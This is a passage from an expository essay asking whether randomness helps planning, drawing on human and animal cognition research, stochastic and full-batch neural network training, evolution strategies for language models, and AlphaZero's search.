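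In 2026 ARC opened the problem of random networks to outside competitors. Competitors could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. The first main phase used networks 32 layers deep, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers widened the networks and halved their depth to give ARC's approach a better chance. Entries close on 17 October 2026.

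*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, describes two teams that replaced random inputs with the same fixed set of 66,048 directions. Adjusted for the amount of computing used, their errors were 1.44 and 1.55 in ten million, compared with 1.55 for a leading entry that used random samples. The fixed set did as well as random sampling here too, although a method of this kind still relies on its samples being representative and so isn't mechanistic. The survey relied partly on a language model, and it could not cover the top of the leaderboard, where the errors were far smaller and nobody had published a method.

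The hardest part of ARC's programme is finding the explanations. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing, in any reasonable time, beyond what one could learn by running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would not help. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording the structure while training creates it, but it does not yet have one non-trivial example of this step that it fully understands. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives a less than even chance that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

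## Noise in human and animal thinking

Brains have to plan quickly, and they are noisy. People who answer the same question twice in an hour often give different answers, even though they have learned nothing in between. If noise reduces the computation needed to search for plans, brains could well have evolved to use it, and some psychologists and neuroscientists believe they did.

### Where the variation arises

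In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of noise in people's judgements. Sensory noise enters before the thinking starts, for example in the light-sensitive cells of the eye. Computational noise arises while the brain works out the answer. Response noise enters afterwards, as when a finger presses the wrong key. They argue that most of the variation is computational, so noise in a planner would affect how it proposes and scores plans more than how it carries them out.

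Their main evidence from perception is an experiment that Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues published in 2016. Participants saw a series of tilted striped patches, each a clue to which of several answers was right, and had to combine the clues. Their errors best fitted the pattern expected from computational noise, which would disturb the evidence for each answer separately after every patch and build up over the series. Sensory noise would instead blur the tilt of a patch and so shift the evidence for all the answers together, while response noise would enter once, at the end.

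The researchers also showed people the same series more than once. Someone who consistently uses a bad method makes the same mistakes each time, while noise makes the mistakes vary. By this test, random variation in the inference accounted for two thirds of the noise in people's behaviour. A later experiment on visual search gave a similar result when people could look for as long as they liked, but sensory noise mattered more when they had little time.

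People are also inconsistent when choosing between gambles, and sensory noise explains little of this because they can read the odds in plain numbers. If two gambles have similar average payouts, people reverse their choice about 25% of the time when they see the pair again. Some of these reversals come from a gradual drift towards safer choices, but one analysis that allowed for the drift still found more than 14% of repeated choices inconsistent.

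People choose much more consistently when one gamble is plainly better. For example, one gamble may offer a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and the other a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. In two studies of such pairs, choices were inconsistent only 2.39% and 5.48% of the time. Accidentally pressing the wrong key doesn't explain the difference, because people would do that about as often with these pairs as with any others. One explanation is that people weigh money and risk slightly differently each time they choose. This can change their choice when the gambles are close, but no sensible weighting favours a plainly worse gamble.

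None of these experiments can show that the variation is random in the strict sense. Experimenters can repeat a question, but they can't return a participant's brain to its earlier state. Even if the brain is deterministic, the participant could answer differently the second time, and the experimenters would count the difference as noise.

### Slow drifts and sudden jumps

The noise is also heavy-tailed, meaning that most fluctuations are small but very large ones are more common than a normal (bell-shaped) distribution allows. In one experiment, people tried to press a key every three seconds, 1,000 times in a row, without feedback. If each press were off by an independent, normally distributed amount, about one change in 740 between successive intervals would lie more than three standard deviations below the average. In the participants' data, about one in 740 lay roughly five or more standard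 deviations below it.

The errors were also correlated over time. Someone who was pressing too slowly tended to stay slow for many presses, and a large change in either direction tended to follow another large change. Researchers have found similar long-lasting correlations in people's response times in many tasks. In some cases, these correlations explained more of the variation in response time than anything the experimenters had deliberately changed.

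### Sampling one hypothesis at a time

Sanborn and colleagues think that this pattern reveals how the brain handles uncertainty. Calculating the probability of every possible explanation of a scene would take far too long, so on their account the brain draws a few samples instead, using something like Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method in statistics. Suppose someone glimpses a spotted cat and, given what she saw, a leopard is three times as likely as a cheetah. The method works as follows:

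1. Start from some hypothesis, such as a cheetah.
2. Make a small random change to get another one, such as a leopard.
3. Compare their probabilities. If the new hypothesis is more likely, adopt it. If it is less likely, adopt it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, which is one third for a move from leopard back to cheetah.
4. Repeat from the current hypothesis.

If these are the only two candidates, she spends three quarters of the steps on the leopard in the long run. Moves in the two directions are then equally frequent, since 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 × 1. The share of steps she spends on each hypothesis matches its probability, although each step needed only the ratio of two probabilities. If she stops after a few steps, her answer depends on where she started and which changes came up, so she may answer differently next time.

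A chain of this kind produces related errors, because each sample starts from the last one, but it seldom jumps to a distant hypothesis. Sanborn and colleagues therefore favour a version that runs several chains at once. The main chain uses the real probabilities, and the others use flattened ones, which make it easier to pass through unlikely hypotheses, as a high temperature does in simulated annealing. Suppose the only route between two good hypotheses passes through one that is a hundred times less likely. The main chain accepts that step one time in a hundred, while a chain that uses the square roots of the probabilities accepts it one time in ten. The main chain occasionally swaps places with one of the others, which moves it to a quite different hypothesis.

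This version reproduces the long-lasting correlations, the clusters of large changes and some of the heavy tails. It also described most participants better than rival models did in a price-prediction task. In another study, people who tried to name heights at random produced roughly the real distribution of heights, but their consecutive answers were too close together and kept rising or falling for too long. Models with several chains explained this best.

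The account still has gaps. The tails in the three-second experiment may be heavier than the model can produce unless the distribution it samples from is itself heavy-tailed. Sanborn and colleagues say the model still has to be extended to choices between gambles. Nobody has applied it to the tasks that researchers used to show that perceptual noise is computational, so the best evidence on where the noise arises comes from different experiments than the best evidence for sampling.

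They nevertheless conclude that noise is an essential feature of thinking, because sampling is noisy by nature. If the brain does sample, removing the noise without changing anything else would leave it stuck on one hypothesis. But a brain could explore hypotheses in some other way, and even a brain that samples may not need randomness, since statisticians run the same method on computers with pseudorandom numbers, which are generated deterministically.

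### Chaos in place of noise

Researchers have a similar disagreement about neurons. Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, showed that under some conditions the random firing of model neurons amounts to Markov chain Monte Carlo. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (2016) found that sampling accounts for much of the structure of neural variability in the brain area that first processes what the eyes see. Pecevski, Buesing and Maass (2011), in *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks*, went further and called trial-to-trial variability one of the "necessary ingredients" of the computation.

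Terada and Toyoizumi, of the Japanese institute RIKEN, have since built a network of artificial neurons that samples without any random firing, described in *Chaotic neural dynamics facilitate probabilistic computations through sampling* (2024). They gave the network two clues to an object's position, one more reliable than the other. Its connections were random at first, and training adjusted them until its output matched the correct probabilities. After training, the network's activity was chaotic. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes one neuron firing for north, another for north-east and so on, with the active neuron changing irregularly. Averaged over time, though, the share of firing for each direction came close to the best possible estimate of its probability.

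Chaos could therefore play the role that Pecevski and colleagues assigned to random firing. *Where's the Noise?* (2015) had already reported a fully deterministic network whose activity showed some of the features researchers expect from sampling.

In *Harnessing and modulating chaos to sample from neural generative models*, Chaudhuri and Handebagh (2024) explain how easily such chaos arises. They connect many model neurons at random and multiply the strength of every connection by a number g. The activity dies away if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1. In one demonstration with 250 neurons and g = 10, two runs whose starting values differed by at most 0.0001 soon had nothing in common.

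They then trained a second network to turn this activity into pictures of faces, with g at 4. Lowering g to 2 made the faces change more slowly, and raising it to 8 made them change faster. This kind of control might be useful to a brain, since a rat trying out a new way of finding food has to stick with it for a while, whereas recognising a face takes less than a second. Chaudhuri and Handebagh also point out that if each neuron has independent noise, the noise tends to average out in a large network, while chaos makes the whole network vary together.

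Chaos may help with harder searches too. A neuroscience institute in Tokyo (IRCN, 2022) describes a brain-inspired network that uses chaos to search for the best solutions to hard combinatorial problems. The institute says the time needed grows more slowly with problem size than with earlier methods.

These are all computer models or purpose-built hardware, so they show that a brain could use chaos but not that any brain does. Taro Toyoizumi says experimenters have seen the effect of disturbing a single neuron spread quickly to others, but that researchers still debate whether the brain is chaotic. The models do show that a network can sample without noise, which refutes the claim that sampling requires it.

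### Weak signals and thresholds

Noise can also help an animal notice something faint, much as it helps a gauge that rounds its readings. Suppose a nerve cell fires only when its input exceeds 1, and a passing predator produces an input of 0.8. Without noise, the cell never fires. If noise adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to each input, the total exceeds 1 whenever that amount is above 0.2, which happens 30% of the time. If the predator stays for ten independent readings, the cell has a 97% chance of firing at least once. With no predator, the total never exceeds 0.5, so the cell never gives a false alarm. Physicists call this effect stochastic resonance.

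With too much noise, the cell's firing is very weak evidence of a predator. If the random amount lies between −5 and 5, the cell fires on 48% of readings with a predator and 40% of readings without one.

| Random amount added | Threshold of 1: fires with predator / without | Threshold of 0.5: fires with predator / without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 30% / 0% | 80% / 0% |
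| Between −5 and 5 | 48% / 40% | 53% / 45% |

The last column shows a cell with a better threshold. It does best with no noise, and even in moderate noise it does better than the first cell. Noise helps the first cell only because its threshold is too high for this signal.

In *Re: the virtues of noise*, Yudkowsky (2003) objected to an experiment with crickets that noise got more information out of the cell because the cell loses information, and that a method designed from scratch could extract more from the signal without the noise. He added that noise could never fundamentally improve an algorithm without violating the second law of thermodynamics. That claim is too strong, because the absent-minded driver does better by flipping a coin than by following any fixed rule available to him, and doing so violates no law of physics.

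A 1996 *New Scientist* article, which Atkins (2003) posted in the same discussion, describes experiments of this kind. In 1993 Frank Moss and Lon Wilkens attached a hair from a crayfish's tail, with its nerve, to a post that vibrated weakly, like water near a swimming fish. As they added random vibrations, the nerve began to respond to the weak signal, but when the noise grew too strong, it swamped the signal. Jacob Levin found the same rise and fall in response in crickets exposed to faint air currents.

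According to the article, nobody knew at the time whether either animal benefited in the wild. In 1999 Moss, Wilkens and David Russell reported that young paddlefish, which sense the weak electric fields of plankton, caught prey from further away when the water carried moderate electrical noise. So noise can help a whole animal as well as a single nerve. But it helps the animal detect prey, and a planner that already has the information it needs gets no such benefit.

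### Would evolution have removed useless chaos?

In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that chaos is probably useful to brains. It occurs in many parts of the brain and in many species, and they write that evolution would probably have removed it from many more of the places where we find it if it were no help. Brains can also behave regularly, which Heninger and Johnson take as a sign that both chaotic and regular behaviour matter.

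The best example of chaos in the brain in Heninger and Johnson's *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) comes from the part of a rabbit's brain that first processes smells. Activity there is normally chaotic, but when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, the activity settles into a regular rhythm specific to that smell. Heninger and Johnson interpret the chaos as a store of rhythms that the animal can retrieve quickly. They also suggest, more tentatively, that chaos could amplify microscopic noise and make an animal unpredictable when that is an advantage, or help it respond to sudden changes.

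Other examples look more like side effects. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds the same way to every flash. Above nine, it can't finish one response before the next flash arrives, so its responses repeat every two flashes, and above twelve they repeat every four. Above fifteen the responses become chaotic, and people see a flicker. In the whole brain, chaos is clearest during epileptic seizures, and researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show any.

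Yudkowsky's comparison with birds and gravity in *Worse Than Random*, made fifteen years earlier, suggests the reply that brains may have adapted to unavoidable chaos without benefiting from it. Chaudhuri and Handebagh's random network becomes chaotic as soon as its connections are strong enough. If a brain needs strong connections for other reasons, chaos may come with them, and evolution would remove the chaos only if removing it did more good than harm.

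Evolution has left some harmful noise in the brain. Carl Zimmer reports in WIRED (2008) that axons, the fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, can't be thinner than about a tenth of a micron because noise would drown out the signal. He suggests that without this limit, more neurons could fit into a head and people might be far smarter. He also reports that the brain reduces the effect of noise by sending the same signal along 10 to 30 neurons and comparing the copies.

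Even if chaos is useful, brains may not need true randomness. Heninger and Johnson suggest that an ordinary computer might be unable to reproduce a mental ability that depends on chaos amplifying quantum effects. Nobody has identified such an ability. Terada and Toyoizumi's network got its nearly optimal estimates from chaos in a computer simulation, which had no quantum effects to amplify.

### Turning the noise down

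If reducing the noise in a brain made it think worse, that would not decide between the two views, since a brain that had merely adapted to noise would also be poorly adjusted to its absence. In the table above, a cell with a threshold of 1 stops detecting predators when the noise disappears, although a cell with a threshold of 0.5 would then detect every one. A fair test would give the brain time to readjust, by learning or over generations, before measuring its performance. The result would support Heninger and Johnson if the brain still did worse, and Yudkowsky if it recovered or improved.

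Experiments on songbirds come closest to such a test. A young zebra finch babbles before it settles on a song, and one area at the front of its brain drives much of this variation. In 2005 Bence Ölveczky and colleagues temporarily silenced the area, and the young birds' songs immediately became much more uniform. In the 1980s Sarah Bottjer and colleagues had found that destroying the area disrupted song learning in young birds, while adults that already knew their song still sang it normally after the same damage. Together, these results are good evidence that variation helps birds learn by trial and error. But the area also sends signals that steer the song towards improvements, so the damage removed more than noise. The birds were also learning a skill, not searching for a plan in their heads, and the experiments don't show whether the variation is random or chaotic.

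Charles Findling and colleagues found that noise in how people update their estimates of rewards can help when the rewards change abruptly. Sanborn and colleagues, who report this result, also note that noise can do harm, for example when a driver has to press the correct pedal, and that the best surgeons stand out partly because they are steady.

The most direct evidence about planning comes from *4-in-a-row*, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many for anyone to examine. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts people's moves. The model scores positions by features such as three pieces in a line and searches further along the most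 promising sequence of moves, rather like A*. Its designers added random errors to the scores and made the model overlook some features at random, because without this randomness it would not make human-like mistakes.

When researchers fit this model to real players, they find that experts look further ahead and overlook fewer features than novices. Better planners therefore seem to have less of this noise. But experts differ from novices in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that reducing the noise would by itself improve someone's play. It also doesn't show whether some noise in proposing moves would help, because the model's noise affects how players evaluate positions.

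## Random noise in the training of neural networks

Researchers can't regrow a brain without its noise, but they can do something close to this with artificial neural networks. Training a network is also a search. The candidates are settings of the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next, and the target is the tiny share of settings with which the network does its task well. The usual training method makes many random choices. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed these choices to see what the networks would lose.

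### Following the slope

A training program measures the network's errors on a set of examples with a score called the loss. It then works out the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

Suppose a program has to learn w, the number of minutes it takes to cross a bridge, from three recorded crossings of 1, 2 and 6 minutes. If the loss is the average squared error, its slope is 2(w − 3). The program starts at w = 0, where the slope is −6, so with a step size of 0.1 it moves to 0.6. It then approaches the average, 3, in ever smaller steps.

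Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from one randomly chosen example or a small random batch. At w = 0 the three crossings give slopes of −2, −4 and −12, which average to the full slope of −6. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) states more generally that the batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. A single estimate can still be far off. At w = 3 the full slope is zero and gradient descent stops, but a step based on a single crossing would move w by −0.4, −0.2 or +0.6. With stochastic gradient descent, w therefore keeps moving around 3 unless the program shrinks its steps.

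Programmers accept noisy gradient estimates because they take little computation. With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, a program can take 390 steps with the computation needed for one full gradient. Making the batch four times as large only halves the typical error of the estimate. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives computational and statistical reasons for using the stochastic method, as well as reasons based on the shape of the loss.

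Batch noise is a by-product of saving computation, and a programmer with more computing power could reduce it. Programmers add other kinds of noise for their effects. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. Image networks often train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, and some methods add random amounts to the inputs, the labels or the gradient. The starting weights are usually random because units that started out identical would receive identical corrections and stay identical, though a fixed list of unequal numbers would also prevent this.

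### A random step and a step downhill

A program could also search without a gradient, by stepping in a random direction and keeping the step if the loss falls. On an evenly sloping surface in n dimensions, one for each weight, a random step of length 1 has a component in each of n perpendicular directions, one of which is straight downhill. The squares of the components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and a typical component is about 1/√n.

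In a network with n weights, a random step therefore makes about 1/√n of the progress of a step straight downhill. That is a hundredth with 10,000 weights and a thousandth with a million. Half of the random steps also lead uphill, so the program has to test each step and reverse the uphill ones.

Changing one weight at a time can be even less efficient. If only one unidentified weight in a million matters, only one step in a full round of a million is useful. A random step changes all the weights at once, so it always changes the important one a little. But a fixed pattern that raises half the weights and lowers the other half by equal amounts does the same, and a step of length 1 in that pattern moves the important weight by exactly 1/√n, where n is the number of weights.

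For most neural networks, a program can calculate the whole gradient in about the time it takes to run the network a few times. In a network with a million weights, following the gradient makes hundreds of times more progress than testing random steps. Ordinary training is fast because it uses the gradient, and stochastic gradient descent keeps most of the information in it.

### Stuck on a mountain pass

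Noise can nevertheless help gradient descent escape a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. The top of a mountain pass is a saddle point, because it is the lowest point along the ridge and the highest point along the road. Take a loss of x² − y² and a step size of 0.1. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. If y starts at exactly zero, the search converges to the saddle point. If noise shifts the starting value of y to one millionth, y reaches 1 after 76 steps.

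Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent can take exponentially long to get past saddle points, even from a random start, though hardly any starting point is exactly on the ridge. In their example, it passes a series of saddle points, and each takes several times as long to leave as the one before. A version that adds a small random push whenever the ground is nearly level needs only polynomial time.

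That is an advantage over plain gradient descent, but pseudorandom pushes normally work just as well. A program can also measure how the slope changes nearby and move in the direction that curves downwards, but this takes more computation per step. Geiping and colleagues note that deterministic training generally reaches the lowest possible training loss anyway if the network is wide enough.

### Small batches and new examples

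A network can reach low training loss by memorising its examples and still fail on new ones. Many researchers thought noise was essential for generalisation, which is how well a network does on new examples. In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that networks trained with large batches, which make gradient estimates less noisy, generalised worse and ended in sharper minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. New data shift the loss surface slightly, which may raise the loss much more at a sharp minimum than at a wide one.

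Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave this a statistical basis, arguing that sharpness lowers the Bayesian evidence for a model. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, found that much of the damage large batches do to generalization came from training for too few steps. Sharpness is also an unreliable measure, because in many networks multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the sharpness but not the outputs.

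Geiping and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, using all the training data at every step. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures of ten kinds of object. They started from settings tuned for small batches and then changed them one by one.

| Training | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| All images at every step, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
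| Longer training, new schedule of step sizes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| As above, with a limit on the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| As above, with a penalty on the gradients of small blocks and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| As above, with blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty came from earlier mathematical work on what small batches do. To a good approximation, training on batches behaves like training on the full data with an extra term in the loss:

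loss + (step size/4) × average over batches of (length of the batch's gradient)².

In the bridge example, the slopes at w = 3 are 4, 2 and −6. They cancel in the full gradient, but their squares average about 18.7. The extra term therefore favours weights at which the slope is close to zero for every block of data. Geiping and colleagues calculated the term over fixed blocks, without random sampling. Adding it to ordinary stochastic training made no significant difference, as one would expect if the batches already had that effect.

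These runs still used random flips and crops. To remove this randomness too, the researchers made ten altered copies of every picture beforehand and trained on that fixed collection. The network reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for stochastic training on the same collection. The starting weights were still random, but training from the same starting weights always produced the same network, apart from rounding errors.

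The experiment also separates the effect of randomness from that of small batches. When the researchers kept the small batches but used them in the same order every time, accuracy was 95.25%, and they traced the small drop in accuracy to a component of the network that benefits from reshuffling. Adding simple random noise to full-batch training changed accuracy from 75% to 61% or 79%, depending on the kind of noise.

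Full-batch training took about 200 times the computation of the ordinary method, because it needed ten times as many passes through the data, the penalty roughly doubled the work, and the tenfold collection made each pass ten times longer. Geiping and colleagues don't recommend the recipe for practical use. The experiment refutes the claim that networks need random batches to generalise, but it used only one collection of small pictures, so it can't show that the recipe works for every network.

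### Noise as a cure for overfitting

Thirteen years earlier, *Worse Than Random* had predicted this kind of result. Some networks learn better when programmers add noise to their units, and the essay suggests that the noise compensates for a training method that fits the data too closely. A network trained this way on the coin tosses HTTTHHTTH learns that the coin always produces that sequence. Noisy units can't reproduce the sequence exactly, so the network learns a simpler model in which the coin is random.

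The essay illustrates this remedy with a hypothetical network trained on 70 blue and 30 red cards. The network predicts blue with 90% probability because it adjusts too strongly to each card. Its programmer mixes in cards of random colour until the prediction drops to 70%, so the error from the added cards cancels the error from the strong adjustments. But if the original cards came in a repeating pattern of seven blue and three red, the added cards would make that pattern harder to learn. Smaller adjustments would have corrected the prediction without distorting the data.

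In his 2003 post on noise, Yudkowsky cited a result by Christopher Bishop that training with noisy inputs amounts to adding a term to the loss. A simple case shows why. Suppose a program predicts y as w times x, and someone adds to x a random amount with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The average squared error is then

(y − wx)² + σ²w².

The second term penalises large weights, and a programmer can add it directly instead of adding noise to the inputs. For a network with many layers, the penalty approximates the effect of the noise only when the noise is small.

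Geiping and colleagues' penalty did the same for batch noise, so on the main point their results support Yudkowsky. He also allowed that noise might be a good approximation to better methods while needing less computation, and here it needed only a two-hundredth as much. But his advice to fix the training method directly is harder to follow than the card example suggests, because it took years of work on stochastic training to find out which penalty to add.

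A more recent paper, *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025), gives a better account of why batch noise helps. It points out that random batches differ from one another much as new data would differ from the training data. If a solution suits some batches and not others, it probably depends on chance features of the sample.

One experiment used artificial loss surfaces with only two weights. Each surface was the average of 30 functions drawn from a pool. Every function in the pool had a minimum at the same good point and a peak or a dip somewhere else, so an unlucky draw could produce a false minimum deeper and wider than the good one. Stochastic gradient descent still tended to leave the false minimum, because the functions' gradients differed there. Its average loss on the whole pool was 5.3, compared with between 11 and 14 for plain gradient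 descent and gradient descent with added Gaussian noise.

Noise that didn't depend on the data was therefore far less useful than noise that came from it. This qualifies Yudkowsky's picture, in which noise only blurs the data, because the differences between batches contain information about which solutions to trust. But a program can measure that information without relying on chance. When Lan and colleagues added penalties for disagreement to stochastic training, the results improved further. In one regression task, a penalty that random batches don't supply cut the best test loss by 14%. In an image network, adding a penalty made training take about 2.2 times as long. They didn't try the penalties without random batches, so their experiments don't show whether the penalties alone would have been enough.

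A more radical view is that the training method hardly matters, because most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise. If so, even drawing random weights until some fit the data would work, given unlimited time. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved that, for a simple kind of network, this method generalises when the network is deep compared with its width, but not when it is wide compared with its depth.

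### Thirty random copies of a language model

Researchers have recently revived random steps in weight space to train large language models, the networks behind AI chatbots. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, make several copies of a network, add different random amounts to all the weights of each copy, and score each copy. They then move the original network's weights towards those of the copies that scored above average and away from those of the copies that scored below.

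Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to seven models with between half a billion and eight billion weights. The task was to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with given numbers, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. With only 30 copies per step, accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points on average. The best of the standard methods they tried, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, raised it by 21.4 points. GRPO has a model write several answers to each question, then uses the gradient to make the better ones more likely.

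This looks impossible because so little of each step follows the gradient. Averaging N random directions, weighted by score, gives a step that points partly along the gradient, but in a network with n weights only about √(N/n) of the step goes that way. With 30 copies and four billion weights, that is less than one part in 10,000.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found out where the rest of the movement goes. They trained a model with four billion weights on four tasks in turn. Evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far. Most of that distance was a random walk through directions that hardly affect the task. According to their theory, the squared length of such a walk is

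(step size)² × number of weights × number of steps / number of copies.

With a step size of 0.00075 and 100 steps per task, this gives a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00.

So evolution strategies succeed because most of the random changes to the weights have little effect, while the few that remain improve the model. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that a small subset of larger changes has most of the effect on task performance, and that bigger models need fewer randomly changed copies.

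The random movement may be harmful. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO, although evolution strategies did better than GRPO on a test of following instructions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) attributes a loss of earlier abilities to the method, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* argues that nobody has verified that the drift itself causes forgetting.

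Evolution strategies are most useful where a gradient is unavailable or hard to calculate. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that calculates only with whole numbers, which makes ordinary training awkward. They used up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per step. They also proved that, under suitable conditions and with small enough perturbations, the method's update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows.

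Getting an accurate gradient in this way takes many trials. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), the sampling variance for an m × n table of weights is proportional to mn + 1. With a thousand rows and a thousand columns, a program would need about a million random directions just to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient itself. Changing the million weights one at a time would take about as many trials and, on an even slope, give the gradient exactly. But the random method can make some progress with far fewer trials, without having to guess which weights matter.

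Even in training, these programs use pseudorandom noise rather than true randomness. Qiu and colleagues store only the seed for each copy of the network and regenerate the noise from it when they need it again. Sarkar and colleagues use a deterministic generator for the same purpose.

### The training and the trained planner

All these random choices happen during training. Afterwards, the weights are fixed, and programmers switch off dropout and stop drawing batches. The network is then deterministic, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

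Qiu and colleagues searched for better weights by adding random noise to the weights of each copy of the model, but the copies solved puzzles without randomness. Each copy always chose the word it scored highest, so it gave the same answer to the same question every time.

Chance in training affects which planner is produced. Hoy and colleagues repeated their runs with three different seeds and compared how much training on one task changed the model's answers on the others. With evolution strategies, that side effect averaged 53% of the change on the trained task, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. Someone who wants to know how a trained planner behaves therefore has to test that planner, since another run of the same program may produce a different one. This variation between planners doesn't make any one planner's decisions vary from one occasion to the next.

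Conversely, programmers could train a network without any randomness, as Geiping and colleagues nearly did, and then have it choose its actions at random. So evidence that noise helps training can't show that a planner needs noise to plan. Many language models pick their words at random when they answer, but that randomness comes from a separate step, and the people who run a model can adjust it or switch it off without changing the model's weights.

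## Random sampling when trained systems plan

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, made many random choices during training but stopped making them when it played matches. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes both modes.

AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and returns a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at how good the move is. It also returns a value for the position, between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. The program then explores a tree of possible continuations, one path at a time, and calls each path a simulation. At every position on the path, it takes the move with the highest score:

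Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the simulations that have taken this move so far, and n is their number. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected. With c = 1 and 100 simulations so far, the scores might look like this:

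| Move | Tries (n) | Average value (Q) | Network's probability (P) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| B | 19 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| C | 2 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.283 |

The next simulation takes move C, although C has the lowest average. If the result is as poor as before, C's bonus falls to about 0.25 and the program returns to A. If the result is a certain win, C's average rises to 0.30 and the program tries C again next. *Chess AI* (2021) sets out the full version, in which c also grows slowly during the search, so the program gradually explores a little more.

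This method is called Monte Carlo tree search, after the casino, because earlier programs judged a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaZero instead uses its network's estimate of the position's value, so its search involves no random games. In a match, it plays the move it has tried most often in its search. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Small differences in timing may have changed how many simulations it completed in the minute it had for each move, but its search did not rely on those differences.

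### Noise for the practice games

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and in those games it used randomness in two places. Before each search, the program changed the network's probabilities for the moves available in the current position, known as the root of the tree:

new P = 0.75 × P + 0.25 × random share.

The random shares add up to 1, and a few moves usually get most of that. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 0.001. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per turn in training, and with c = 1 the move's bonus is still below 0.03 after all of them, so the search will probably never try it. If the move draws a random share of 0.4, its probability rises to about 0.1, and its bonus passes 1 after about 100 simulations. The program then tries the move, and can still reject it if it turns out badly.

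After the search, the program also chose its move at random, with each move's probability proportional to the number of times the search had tried it. If the search had tried three moves 600, 150 and 50 times, the program played them with probabilities of 75%, 19% and 6%.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. Without randomness, it would have repeated the same game against itself until training changed the network, and so learned from very few positions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) attributes the noise at the root of the search to this need for varied games. *AlphaViT* (2024) describes a related program that gets variety by sometimes picking a root move at random. A large collection of different starting positions might also work, but someone would have to compile it.

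In matches, an opponent who has beaten a program that plays without randomness can try to win again by repeating the same moves.

### Two slot machines

*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) explains that AlphaZero's bonus comes from a rule for playing slot machines. Suppose machine A pays out on 60% of plays and machine B on 40%, but the player doesn't know this. She tries each once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average. There is a 16% chance that A loses its first play and B wins. She then never returns to A, because its average stays at zero while B's stays above zero. To avoid this, she has to keep exploring, which she can do in several ways.

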